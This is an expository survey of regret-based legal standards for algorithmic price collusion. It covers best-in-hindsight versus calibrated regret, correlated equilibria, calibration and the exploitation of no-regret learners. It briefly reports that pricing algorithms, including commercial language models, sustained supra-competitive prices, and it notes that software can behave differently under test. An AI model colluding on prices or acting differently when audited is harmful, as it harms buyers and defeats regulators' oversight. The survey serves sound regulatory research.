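# Vanishing best-in-hindsight regret as a collusion standard for learning agents

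## Price competition, regret and what a collusion standard must do

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing software reaches high prices and keeps them there without any agreement between the sellers who run it. Definitions vary, but many describe it as prices that stay high for a long time, according to *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025). The best-known evidence is a set of simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who let copies of Q-learning, a common trial-and-error learning algorithm, set prices against each other without programming them to cooperate. The copies typically captured about 70 percent of the gap between competitive profit and the profit of a perfect cartel, as Nisan and Zerah recount in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026). Later experiments found similar behaviour in commercial language models.

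This is awkward for competition authorities, since American courts look for an agreement and two algorithms may never communicate. One proposal is to look instead at regret, meaning how much more a seller would have earned by pricing differently, given what everyone else did. A seller that keeps its price high to sustain a cartel gives up profit, and that lost profit counts as regret. The proposal has a weaker and a stronger version, which compare the seller's prices with different alternatives. Whether the weaker version is good enough depends a lot on the game the sellers are playing, so we describe the game first.

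### The pricing game

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, model a market in which sellers meet over many rounds. In each round seller $i$ posts a price $p_i$ from a finite list. It pays a fixed cost $c_i$ for each unit, and it sells a quantity $x_i$ between 0 and 1 that depends on all the posted prices and never rises when its own price goes up. Its profit for the round is

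$$u_i(p_i, p_{-i}) = (p_i - c_i)\, x_i(p_i, p_{-i}),$$

where $p_{-i}$ stands for the other sellers' prices. Demand may change from one round to the next. The seller sees what it sold at the price it posted and nothing about what it would have sold at another.

Their running example has two sellers with costs 0.1 and 0.2. One buyer arrives each round, with a value for each product drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both prices exceed the buyer's values. In the one-round game, the sellers settle at prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, where neither gains by changing its price alone. A price is competitive if it belongs to any equilibrium of the one-round game, as these do, and supra-competitive if it is above the highest competitive price. The monopoly prices, which maximise the sellers' joint profit,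 are about 0.60 and 0.66.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) puts the same market on a grid of prices in steps of 0.05 and reports profits of 0.159 and 0.114 at the competitive pair. At prices of 0.60 and 0.65, the profits are 0.169 and 0.122, so both sellers are better off. But if seller 1 drops back to 0.50 while seller 2 stays at 0.65, the demand rule gives seller 1 about 0.175. This small gain of about 0.006 a round makes the high pair unstable in a single round, and it is also the regret that a test would have to detect.

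The gap between the competitive and monopoly prices varies widely between markets. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the lowest-priced seller takes every buyer, and competition between two sellers with equal costs pushes the price to within a step or two of cost. Nisan and Zerah use logit demand, under which a small price cut wins only a few extra buyers. If buyers in this model must buy from one of the sellers, the competitive price is $c + 2/\mu$, where $c$ is cost and $\mu$ measures how sensitive buyers are to price. The monopoly price is then infinite, because buyers will pay any price.

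### Three kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, and if the players randomise, they do so independently. The prices 0.50 and 0.55 above are an example without randomising.

In a correlated equilibrium, the players' actions need not be independent. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately recommends to each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player, on hearing its recommendation, does best by following it. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires less. Each player must choose before hearing its recommendation whether to always follow the mediator or always play one fixed action, and it prefers to follow.

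*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) separates the three with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to pick at random, which produces a tie a third of the time and gives each player an average score of −2. If a mediator instead draws one of the six pairs of moves that are not ties, with equal probability, and tells each player their own move, the average rises to 0. A player told "paper" knows that the other is equally likely to have rock or scissors. Playing paper then scores 0 on average, and switching risks a tie, so the player obeys and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

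If the mediator instead uses only two pairs, scissors against paper and paper against scissors, with equal chance, following still pays 0 on average. Committing in advance to rock also pays 0, while committing to paper pays −3.5 and committing to scissors pays −2.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "paper" knows that the other holds scissors and would switch to rock.

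Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria can therefore include outcomes, possibly with high prices, that the other two exclude. The two correlated notions matter for learning sellers because each corresponds to one of the measures of regret. Roughly, if every seller has low regret of the stronger kind, their play is a correlated equilibrium, and if every seller has low regret of the weaker kind, it is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

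### Two measures of regret

Maiti and colleagues write both measures with one formula. Take a replacement rule $\sigma$, which assigns to each price another price (or the same one). Let $u^t(p)$ be the profit a seller would have made in round $t$ at price $p$, with everybody else's prices as they actually were. Over $T$ rounds in which the seller posted $p^1, \dots, p^T$, its average regret against the rule is

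$$R(\sigma) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,u^t(\sigma(p^t)) - u^t(p^t)\,\right].$$

Best-in-hindsight regret, often called external regret, is the largest value of $R(\sigma)$ over constant rules, which send every price to the same one. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is the largest value over all rules. (Internal regret is closely related but allows only one price to be replaced.) With 19 possible prices there are 19 constant rules and about $2 \times 10^{24}$ rules in total, but calibrated regret can be computed without checking every rule. It is the sum, over the prices the seller used, of the gain from the best single substitute on the rounds where it used that price.

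Regret vanishes when its average tends to zero or below as the rounds go on. Since the constant rules are among the full set, vanishing calibrated regret implies vanishing best-in-hindsight regret. The converse fails, and ten rounds are enough to see it. The learner has three actions:

| Rounds | Action played | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | C | 0 | 1 | 3 |

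The learner earns 5 in the first half and 15 in the second, for a total of 20. It would have earned 5 by playing A throughout, and 15 by playing either B or C throughout. The best fixed action therefore earns 5 less than the learner actually did, so best-in-hindsight regret is −0.5 a round and the learner passes. But playing B whenever it played A would have gained 1 in each of five rounds while keeping its good choice of C, so calibrated regret is +0.5 a round.

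Best-in-hindsight regret misses the mistake because the learner's gains in the good half offset its losses in the bad half, and no fixed action does well in both. Hartline explains that a learner playing A at some times and C at others has shown that it can tell those times apart. Calibrated regret, the stronger measure, tests whether the learner made full use of that ability.

The example needs its third action because, with only two, vanishing best-in-hindsight regret implies vanishing calibrated regret, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. With two actions, there are only three rules for changing what was played: always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange the two. The regret against the exchange is the sum of the regrets against the two constant rules, so if neither of those is positive in the long run, the exchange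 regret cannot be either. The choice of standard can therefore matter only in markets where a seller has at least three possible prices, which is a very weak restriction.

### Multiplicative weights and mean-based learners

A seller does not need to understand its market to keep best-in-hindsight regret low. The usual method is multiplicative weights, also known as exponential weights, which Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace to game theory in the early 1950s and then through a string of independent rediscoveries. The learner keeps a running total $U_a$ of what each action $a$ would have earned so far, and picks $a$ with probability proportional to

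$$(1+\varepsilon)^{U_a/h},$$

where $h$ is the largest possible payoff and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and payoffs are 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles each time it would have paid. After one action has paid three times and another once, the weights are 8 and 2, and the learner picks the first with probability four fifths. In practice the learning rate is far smaller.

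The randomness is essential. An opponent who can predict the next action can make it pay 0 and all the others pay 1, and the learner's regret then stays at half a point a round or more, however long play lasts. With randomness, and with $\varepsilon$ set to $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ for $k$ actions and $n$ rounds, Hartline gives the bound

$$\text{expected regret per round} \le 2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

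The guarantee requires no assumption about where the payoffs come from. Arora and colleagues point out that their version holds even against an adversary who knows the learner's current probabilities.

With 19 prices, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.0034, a little over half of the 0.006 that seller 1 could gain by undercutting in the example above. With ten thousand rounds it is 0.034, far too loose to rule out a missed gain of that size. Both figures assume a learner that sees what every price would have earned. A seller that sees only its own sales can use EXP3, a variant that also tries out prices at random and scales up the results of rarely tried ones. The bound Hartline quotes for EXP3 is about 0.02 after a million rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and an actual run may do much better, but regret is only guaranteed to vanish in the long run, which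 may have to be very long.

Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, show how to convert any learner with low best-in-hindsight regret into one with low calibrated regret, the stronger measure. The conversion runs one copy of the learner for each action and uses that copy to limit regret on the rounds when its action comes up. In Hartline's account, the best version of the regret bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of actions.

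Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call a learner mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose past record is clearly worse than another's. Formally, for a tolerance $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as the horizon $T$ grows, the learner plays action $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever $i$'s total payoff so far trails some other action's by more than $\gamma T$. Standard forms of multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based, as is Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to the totals and plays the action with the highest result. But Nisan and Zerah note that multiplicative weights stops being mean-based when its learning rate falls over time, which is how people naturally run it when they don't know the horizon. They also note that no learner with vanishing internal regret is mean-based.

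Being mean-based is a different property from having low regret. If each half of the table lasted half a million rounds, B would lead on total payoff until the last round, when C would tie it. A mean-based learner would therefore play B almost throughout and earn about 1.5 a round, with almost no regret of either kind. The player in the table earned 2 a round but has calibrated regret of 0.5. A player that earns more can easily have more regret, because regret compares a player's payoff with what it could have earned by improving its own choices.

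### Why judge a seller by its regret

Hartline and colleagues base their standard on the premise that a seller that approximately best responds to its market is not colluding. In their view, a seller colludes when it keeps its price higher than is in its own interest, given what the other sellers charge. If that is right, a rule against regret never penalises a seller for optimising.

A regret standard is practical because each seller can comply alone. Some algorithms have calibrated regret that vanishes whatever rivals do and however demand moves, so no seller can claim that its competitors made compliance impossible. A seller could not be sure of complying with a rule about the market's price level, since it cannot control that level alone. A regulator can also estimate regret from the seller's own records of prices, sales and costs, without reading source code. Hartline and colleagues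 argue that reading code is expensive, exposes trade secrets, and reveals little about what a deep neural network will do. Testing the software on simulated inputs may not be reliable either, since software can behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests.

A workable rule also has to tolerate prices that move together. Hotels in a business district all know that they face higher demand on weekdays, so they raise their prices on the same days. Calibrated regret allows this because it tests each hotel's weekday price against weekday demand and its weekend price against weekend demand, regardless of how the hotel learned about demand.

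The premise includes a contestable choice, which is to hold rivals' prices fixed when calculating what another price would have earned. A seller might reply that it kept its price high because a cut would have started a price war. That can be rational in a repeated game, where threats of retaliation can sustain high prices in equilibrium even when those prices are not an equilibrium of a single round. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions, which is more or less what a regret standard does. Hartline and colleagues accept this and count high prices that rest on such threats as collusive. This seems to be the right place to draw the line if the aim is to catch what Q-learning did in the simulations, but it is a decision about what competition means and does not follow from the mathematics.

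Failing the test is also weaker evidence of collusion than it may look. Hartline observes that a seller who posts a high price to get others to follow looks the same in the data as one who posts it out of ignorance. He answers that neither is behaving competitively, and that requiring good algorithms does little harm because they are easy to obtain. This is persuasive for a platform seller with millions of transactions, but less so for a shop with a few thousand, given the rates above.

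### What "safe" can mean

Hartline and colleagues (2025) call it a false positive when a competitive algorithm cannot pass the test, and a false negative when an algorithm that enables supra-competitive prices passes. Relaxing the standard from calibrated to best-in-hindsight regret can only let more sellers pass, so any argument against the weaker standard must be about false negatives. Unknown costs can cause false negatives under either standard, because a price that is too high for a seller's true cost may be the best price for a higher cost that the regulator cannot rule out.

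Whether a standard is safe depends on which sellers have to meet it. In the first case, every seller in the market meets the standard. If prices can still stay above the competitive level, enforcing it fully does not protect buyers, and the standard is unsafe in the sense that matters most to a regulator with authority over the whole market.

Or suppose one seller passes the test and its rival ignores it. The rival may then be able to set its own prices so that the compliant seller's algorithm moves to prices the rival prefers. This is the case that matters to a firm deciding which algorithm to buy, or to a regulator whose rules cover only some sellers.

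Researchers use "manipulation" for both situations. Deng and colleagues ask how much an unconstrained player can extract from a learner, without requiring that player to have low regret itself. The 2025 definition by Hartline and colleagues is narrower. Under it, one seller's steering of the other counts as manipulation only if both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium and both satisfy the standard being examined.

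## What calibrated forecasters are guaranteed when they play each other

If every seller in a market has vanishing calibrated regret, the record of their prices approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. The result goes back to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who came to it from the problem of judging weather forecasts. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), they consider a repeated two-player game in which each player forecasts the other's next action and plays the best reply to that forecast, ignoring any effect on later rounds. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the joint record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

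### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, rain falls on 70 percent of the days it gives a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability it uses. A single dry day does not make a 70 percent forecast wrong, but if rain falls on only 500 of a thousand days with that forecast, something is wrong with the forecasts.

Suppose a seller forecasts whether its rival will charge a high price, and gets this record over 20 rounds:

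| Forecast chance of a high price | Rounds | High prices | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.2 |

Each forecast accounts for half the rounds, so the average gap is 0.1. In general, let $N_T(p)$ be the number of rounds out of $T$ with forecast $p$, and let $\rho_T(p)$ be the frequency of high prices on those rounds. The forecaster is calibrated if

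$$\sum_p \frac{N_T(p)}{T}\,\bigl|\rho_T(p) - p\bigr| \to 0 .$$

When there are more than two possible prices, a forecast gives a probability for each price, and the condition has to hold for every price.

Calibration is a weak test of skill. If rain falls every other day, a forecaster who always gives 50 percent is calibrated, and so is one who alternates correctly between 100 percent and 0. Foster and Hart (2023) use this pair to show that calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy. The average squared error is 0.25 for the constant forecast and 0 for the alternating one. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe a forecaster who alternates between 90 and 10 percent and is not calibrated, although these forecasts are more useful than a constant 50 percent.

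A calibrated seller can therefore miss an obvious pattern in its rival's prices and still have no calibrated regret. A seller that always forecasts 50 percent posts the same price every round. That price is the best response to an even mix of high and low prices, so no replacement rule would have earned more.

### Why the record approaches a correlated equilibrium

The proof treats each price $x$ separately, using all the forecasts to which $x$ is a best reply. Expected profit is linear in the forecast probabilities, so if $x$ is a best reply to two forecasts, it is also a best reply to any average of them.

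Suppose a price of 0.55 is the best reply whenever the chance of a high rival price is between 30 and 60 percent. The seller posts 0.55 on 100 rounds when it forecasts a 40 percent chance and on 300 rounds when it forecasts 50 percent. If the forecasts are calibrated, the rival charged a high price on about 40 rounds in the first group and 150 in the second. The total is about 190 rounds out of 400, or 47.5 percent, which is a weighted average of the two forecasts and so lies between 30 and 60 percent. So 0.55 was a best reply to how often the rival actually charged a high price on those 400 rounds.

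The same holds for every price that either player uses in more than a vanishing share of rounds. Suppose a mediator picks a past round at random and recommends to each player the action it took in that round. When a player is told to play 0.55, its rival's actions have the same distribution as in the past rounds where the player chose 0.55. The player therefore does best by following the recommendation, which is the condition that defines a correlated equilibrium.

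The theorem requires each player to break ties by a fixed rule. Foster and Vohra show why with matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players forecast heads with probability one half, which makes heads and tails equally good replies, and both play tails on odd rounds and heads on even ones. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the player who wins when the coins differ loses every round and could have won every round by doing the opposite. Under a fixed rule for ties, the forecast determines the action, so a player cannot play heads in some rounds and tails in others on the same forecast.

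Plausible forecasting methods can fail the calibration condition. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, a player predicts each of the other player's actions with a probability equal to its share of all past rounds. In a three-action game devised by Lloyd Shapley, two such players cycle through six pairs of actions and stay longer at each pair on every pass. The only correlated equilibrium confined to those six pairs gives each a probability of one sixth, and play never comes close to it. The forecasts are miscalibrated because they average over the whole past while the other player is in the middle of a long run of one action.

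### Why the forecaster has to randomise

The theorem assumes calibrated forecasts, but it was not obvious that a player could always produce them. The statistician A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who updates consistently by Bayes' rule must be certain of its own calibration. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, replied with a one-page proof that no such forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. He makes the true chance of rain depend on the forecast through a function that never returns the forecast itself, so the long-run frequency of rain on days with a given forecast differs from that forecast.

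Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes an even simpler adversary, credited to Oakes and Dawid. It makes snow fall on every day when the forecast chance of snow is below 50 percent and on no other day, so the forecast is always off by at least 50 points. A rival with a copy of a seller's forecasting software could do the same by charging a high price only when the software put the chance of a high price below 50 percent.

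The adversary's strategy works only if it knows the forecast before choosing the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prove that a forecaster who may randomise can bring its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as it likes, on any sequence. The adversary may know the method and the whole history, but it must commit to today's weather before the forecaster draws today's forecast. Belot notes that randomising does not help if the adversary still sees the forecast first.

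The 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra gives a short proof that a forecaster can keep its expected calibration score low against any adversary. The proof fixes the number of rounds, allows only forecasts that are multiples of $1/k$, and treats the problem as a zero-sum game in which the forecaster's loss is its calibration score (here with squared gaps). If the adversary had to announce its plan first, even a random plan, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day and forecast the nearest multiple. With many more than $k^3$ rounds, its expected score would be at most $1/k$. By the minimax theorem, the order of announcement doesn't matter in a finite zero-sum game where both players can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a single random method that achieves the same bound against every plan.

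Later work avoids randomising by relaxing the definition of calibration. Smooth calibration, which Foster developed with Sergiu Hart, groups rounds with nearby forecasts, weighted by how close the forecasts are. This removes the jump at 50 percent that the adversary above exploits. If a forecaster uses 49 and 51 percent equally often, and it snows on every 49 percent day and no 51 percent day, snow still falls on half of all days, which is close to both forecasts. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, use a similar weak calibration to get a stronger conclusion. Their players all respond to one public, deterministic prediction, and the record of play approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria. That is closer to what a regulator would want, but competing sellers do not normally share a public forecast of one another's prices.

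### From forecasts to regret

The minimax argument shows that a calibrated method exists but doesn't give a usable one. The 1997 paper gives one by treating forecasting as a game in which each possible forecast is an action and its loss is the squared error. Suppose a forecaster gives 70 percent on rounds where high prices come up only half the time. Its average squared error on those rounds is 0.29, and forecasting 50 percent would have reduced it to 0.25. Its regret for the 70 percent forecasts is therefore 0.04 a round, which is the square of the 0.2 calibration gap. So a forecaster whose calibrated regret vanishes in this game is calibrated, up to the fineness of its list of forecasts.

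The converse also holds. A seller that best responds to calibrated forecasts has vanishing calibrated regret in the pricing game, because each price it charged was a best reply to the mix of rival prices it faced when charging it. But a seller can also achieve vanishing calibrated regret without forecasting, and it has good reason to do so when there are more than two sellers, because a forecast must then cover the joint behaviour of all its rivals. A seller with four rivals and 19 possible prices for each would need a probability for each of 130,321 combinations. To calculate its regret, the seller needs to know only its own prices and what each would have earned.

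Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* uses regret directly, in a procedure called regret matching. After playing an action $j$, the player calculates, for every other action $k$, how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had played $k$ every time it played $j$. If the gain is positive, the player switches to $k$ with probability proportional to the gain. It repeats $j$ with the remaining probability.

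In the first five rounds of the three-action table in the previous section, the learner played A and earned 1 each time, while B would have earned 2 and C nothing. Its average regret for not having played B is 1 per round, and for C it is zero. If the probability of switching to an action is 1/20 of the average regret for not having played it, the learner plays B in round six with probability 1/20 and A with probability 19/20. If all players follow this procedure, then with probability one the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

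The result can fail without the chance of staying put. Two people may want to choose the same side of a corridor but start on opposite sides. If both always switch when switching looks better, they will swap sides forever.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that if a player uses regret matching, an opponent who knows the procedure could keep the player's regrets positive. A seller that used it could therefore fail to comply because of what its rivals did. This matters for a legal standard because one of the main arguments for judging sellers by regret was that a seller could comply on its own.

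They also give a version without this weakness. Write $R(j,k)$ for the regret about having played $j$ when $k$ was available. The player chooses probabilities $q$ that balance the flows between actions:

$$\sum_k q_k R(k,j) = q_j \sum_k R(j,k) \quad \text{for every } j .$$

When each possible replacement is weighted by its current regret, the expected gains in the next round sum to zero whatever the opponents do, because the payoff of each action $j$ enters with a plus sign for every flow into $j$ and a minus sign for every flow out, and the flows balance. The opponents therefore cannot keep pushing the regrets up, and the average regrets shrink towards zero at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Foster and Vohra's 1997 construction uses the same balance.

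### Converting a best-in-hindsight learner

Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, set out in full the conversion mentioned in the previous section, in which a seller with $k$ prices runs one copy of a best-in-hindsight learner for each price. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each copy $a$ proposes its own probabilities $q_{a,j}$ for all the prices $j$.
2. The seller finds probabilities $p$ with $p_j = \sum_a p_a q_{a,j}$ for every price $j$, and draws its price from $p$.
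3. The seller observes the profit $u_j$ that each price would have earned, and feeds copy $a$ the scaled-down profits $p_a u_j$.

An example with two prices shows the arithmetic, although with two prices the weaker guarantee already implies the stronger one. Suppose the copy for the low price proposes low with probability 0.8, and the copy for the high price proposes low with probability 0.4. The seller's probability of charging the low price, $p_L$, must satisfy $p_L = 0.8\,p_L + 0.4\,(1-p_L)$, which gives $p_L = 2/3$. If the low price would have earned 3 this round and the high price 6, the low copy receives those profits multiplied by 2/3, or 2 and 4, and the high copy receives them multiplied by 1/3, or 1 and 2.

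The equation in step 2 means that the seller's price has the same distribution whether the seller draws it from $p$ directly or picks copy $a$ with probability $p_a$ and follows that copy's proposal. Picking a copy this way shows that the copies' scaled profits add up to the seller's actual expected profit. Drawing from $p$ directly means the seller posts price $a$ with probability $p_a$, so copy $a$ can represent the rounds on which the seller posts that price.

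The proof is then one sum. Each copy has low best-in-hindsight regret on the profits it received, so for any price $\sigma(a)$ that might have replaced $a$,

$$\sum_t p_a^t \sum_j q_{a,j}^t u_j^t \;\ge\; \sum_t p_a^t\, u_{\sigma(a)}^t - R ,$$

where $R$ is the bound on a copy's total regret. Adding this up over all $k$ copies gives the seller's expected profit on the left. On the right is what the seller would have earned under the replacement rule $\sigma$, less $kR$. Total calibrated regret is therefore at most $kR$, against any rule and any opponents.

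### How many rounds it takes

The factor $k$ is too pessimistic. The copies share the profits, so they cannot all have large regret, and a finer analysis replaces $k$ with $\sqrt{k}$. Hartline's resulting bound on calibrated regret per round is $2h\sqrt{(k \ln k)/n}$ for $n$ rounds and payoffs up to $h$. To guarantee regret of at most $\varepsilon$, a seller needs about $4h^2\, k\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is $k$ times as many as for best-in-hindsight regret.

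For $\varepsilon = 0.006$, the gain from undercutting in the two-seller market of the previous section, and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bounds give:

| Possible prices | Rounds for best-in-hindsight regret | Rounds for calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 330,000 | 6.2 million |
| 190 | 580,000 | 111 million |

A finer price list only slightly increases the number of rounds a seller needs to meet the weaker standard, but under the stronger one, ten times as many prices requires almost eighteen times as many rounds. Blum and Mansour also prove that an opponent who adapts can force total calibrated regret of order $\sqrt{nk}$, so at tight tolerances the number of rounds must depend somewhat on the number of prices.

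These figures assume that the seller learns what every price would have earned. For a seller that sees only its own sales, Blum and Mansour's method needs on the order of $k^3 \ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and they cite an improvement by Gilles Stoltz that reduces this to $k^2 \ln k/\varepsilon^2$. If the constants are similar, that is over 100 million rounds for 19 prices. A regulator can therefore infer very little about a seller's first hundred thousand sales from a proof that its algorithm has vanishing calibrated regret.

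### What the weaker measure guarantees

Both convergence results follow from one line of algebra. Suppose the one-round game stays the same throughout, and let $z_T(p)$ be the share of the $T$ rounds in which the sellers' prices were $p = (p_i, p_{-i})$. Grouping the rounds by prices, seller $i$'s average regret against a replacement rule $\sigma$ is

$$R_i(\sigma) = \sum_p z_T(p)\,\bigl[u_i(\sigma(p_i), p_{-i}) - u_i(p_i, p_{-i})\bigr].$$

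Seller $i$ would gain the same amount by applying $\sigma$ to recommendations that a mediator drew from $z_T$. When every seller's best-in-hindsight regret vanishes, no constant rule yields a gain in the limit, and the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. When every seller's calibrated regret vanishes, no rule of any kind yields a gain in the limit, and the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

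The algebra works in both directions, so vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, the weaker measure, implies nothing stronger than coarse correlated equilibrium. Sellers who all pass could produce any such equilibrium, including any with high prices.

In the modified rock-paper-scissors game from the previous section, two players who alternate forever between scissors against paper and paper against scissors have no best-in-hindsight regret. But each player would have gained 2 points on half the rounds by playing rock instead of paper, so both have calibrated regret of 1 point per round and fail the stronger test.

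### Limits of the guarantee

Both results apply to the whole record of play, not to any particular round. In Hartline's example, two players of the same rock-paper-scissors game take turns best responding to each other. They cycle through the six pairs of moves that aren't ties in a fixed order. The record converges to the correlated equilibrium that gives each of these pairs a probability of one sixth, but play never settles. Sellers whose record looks competitive could likewise be cycling through a wide range of prices.

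Averaging can also hide a temporary cartel. If a cartel lasted 10,000 rounds out of a million and a seller missed a gain of 0.006 in each of those rounds, it would add 0.00006 to the seller's average regret. A regulator who cared about such episodes would have to measure regret over shorter periods, where the guarantees are weakest.

Nor does calibration determine which equilibrium the players reach. In almost every game, as Foster and Vohra prove, any correlated equilibrium can arise from some pair of calibrated forecasters. To construct them, take a sequence of action pairs with the right frequencies and have each player forecast the other's behaviour given its own next action. The forecasts are calibrated, and each action is a best reply to its forecast. (The exceptions are games with exact ties between payoffs.)

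Players' payoffs can differ a lot from one equilibrium to another. In Shapley's game, the correlated equilibrium on six pairs gives each player an average payoff of 1/2, while the only Nash equilibrium gives each 1/3. Vanishing calibrated regret does not in general guarantee the Nash prices that a regulator might use as the competitive benchmark.

Adding more conditions on the learners may not be enough to make them reach a Nash equilibrium. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every game. If they are right, no efficient learning process can quickly reach one in every game either. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give a second reason that does not depend on computing power. They pair a learner that has vanishing calibrated regret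 with an opponent from a broad class of algorithms that shift gradually between actions. For any such pair, they construct games in which the record of play stays a fixed distance away from every Nash equilibrium, because learning creates useful information that correlates the players' actions.

The record approaches a correlated equilibrium only if every player complies. One seller can keep its calibrated regret low against any rivals, and each of its prices will then be close to a best reply to the rival prices it faced when charging that price. But a rival that ignores the standard may charge prices that are not best replies to anything. It may even give up profit now to influence what the compliant seller charges later. In the long run, though, it cannot earn more against a seller with vanishing calibrated regret than its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by committing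 in advance to a fixed price or a fixed probability distribution over prices.

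## A game in which a leader exploits a no-regret learner

Under the weaker standard, vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, a player who plans ahead can earn more than its Stackelberg value against the learner, sometimes much more. Braverman and colleagues first found this for a seller who plans ahead and a buyer who learns. They had a practical reason to study the question, because earlier work had found that advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning.

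### Selling to a buyer who learns

In their model, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for the item changes at random each round. Suppose the value is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The average value is 1/2, so a seller who earned 1/2 a round would leave the buyer with no surplus. The best fixed price earns only 1/4 a round, which is the seller's Stackelberg value.

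The buyer runs a mean-based learner and keeps a separate record for each value. Each round, it can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item at whatever price the seller has set. The seller gives the item away in the first half of the game and charges 1 for it in the second half.

When the buyer's value is 1, it always bids 1. When its value is 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 a round in the first half and loses 1/2 a round in the second, so the running total for that bid stays above zero until the end and the buyer keeps bidding 1. When its value is 1/4, bidding 1 gains 1/4 a round in the first half and loses 3/4 a round in the second, so the total reaches zero two thirds of the way through and the buyer stops bidding 1. Over $T$ rounds, the seller earns $T/6$ between the halfway and two-thirds points, when it sells every time, and another $T/6$ after that, when it sells half the time, for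 an average of 1/3 a round instead of 1/4.

The buyer has no best-in-hindsight regret. When its value is 1/2, for instance, it ends up with no net gain, the same as if it had never bid. The seller can get arbitrarily close to the full 1/2 a round by offering more options, each free for a while and then overpriced. The same schedule works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers.

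This requires a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, overbidding never helps. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can no longer take everything, but it can still beat the best fixed price by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it over time. This earns 7/24 a round in the example.

Braverman and colleagues also give an improved learning algorithm that protects the buyer. It compares the buyer's results at each value with what the buyer would have earned by copying its own behaviour at lower values. A buyer whose value was 1/2 in every round would have kept a surplus of $T/6$ by copying its behaviour at value 1/4, which meant stopping two thirds of the way through. If the buyer also has no regret of this kind, the seller can do no better than the best fixed price.

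### The two-by-three game

Deng and colleagues show that private values are not needed. In their game a leader chooses Up or Down and a learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell, and $e$ is a small positive number:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, $e$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The original calls the rows Top and Bottom, and sets $e$ to $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the tolerance in the definition of a mean-based learner.)

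The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, which gives the leader 2, but it can't get this by committing. If it plays Up less than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If it plays Up with probability $q$ between 1/2 and $1/(1+e)$, the best reply is Right, and the leader gets $2 - 4q$, which is at most 0. If it plays Up more often than that, the best reply is Left, and the leader gets 0. So the Stackelberg value is 0.

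Against a mean-based learner, the leader does better by playing Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. Take $e = 0.1$ and 1,000 rounds, and suppose for simplicity that the learner always plays the action with the highest running total. The totals develop as follows:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
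| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

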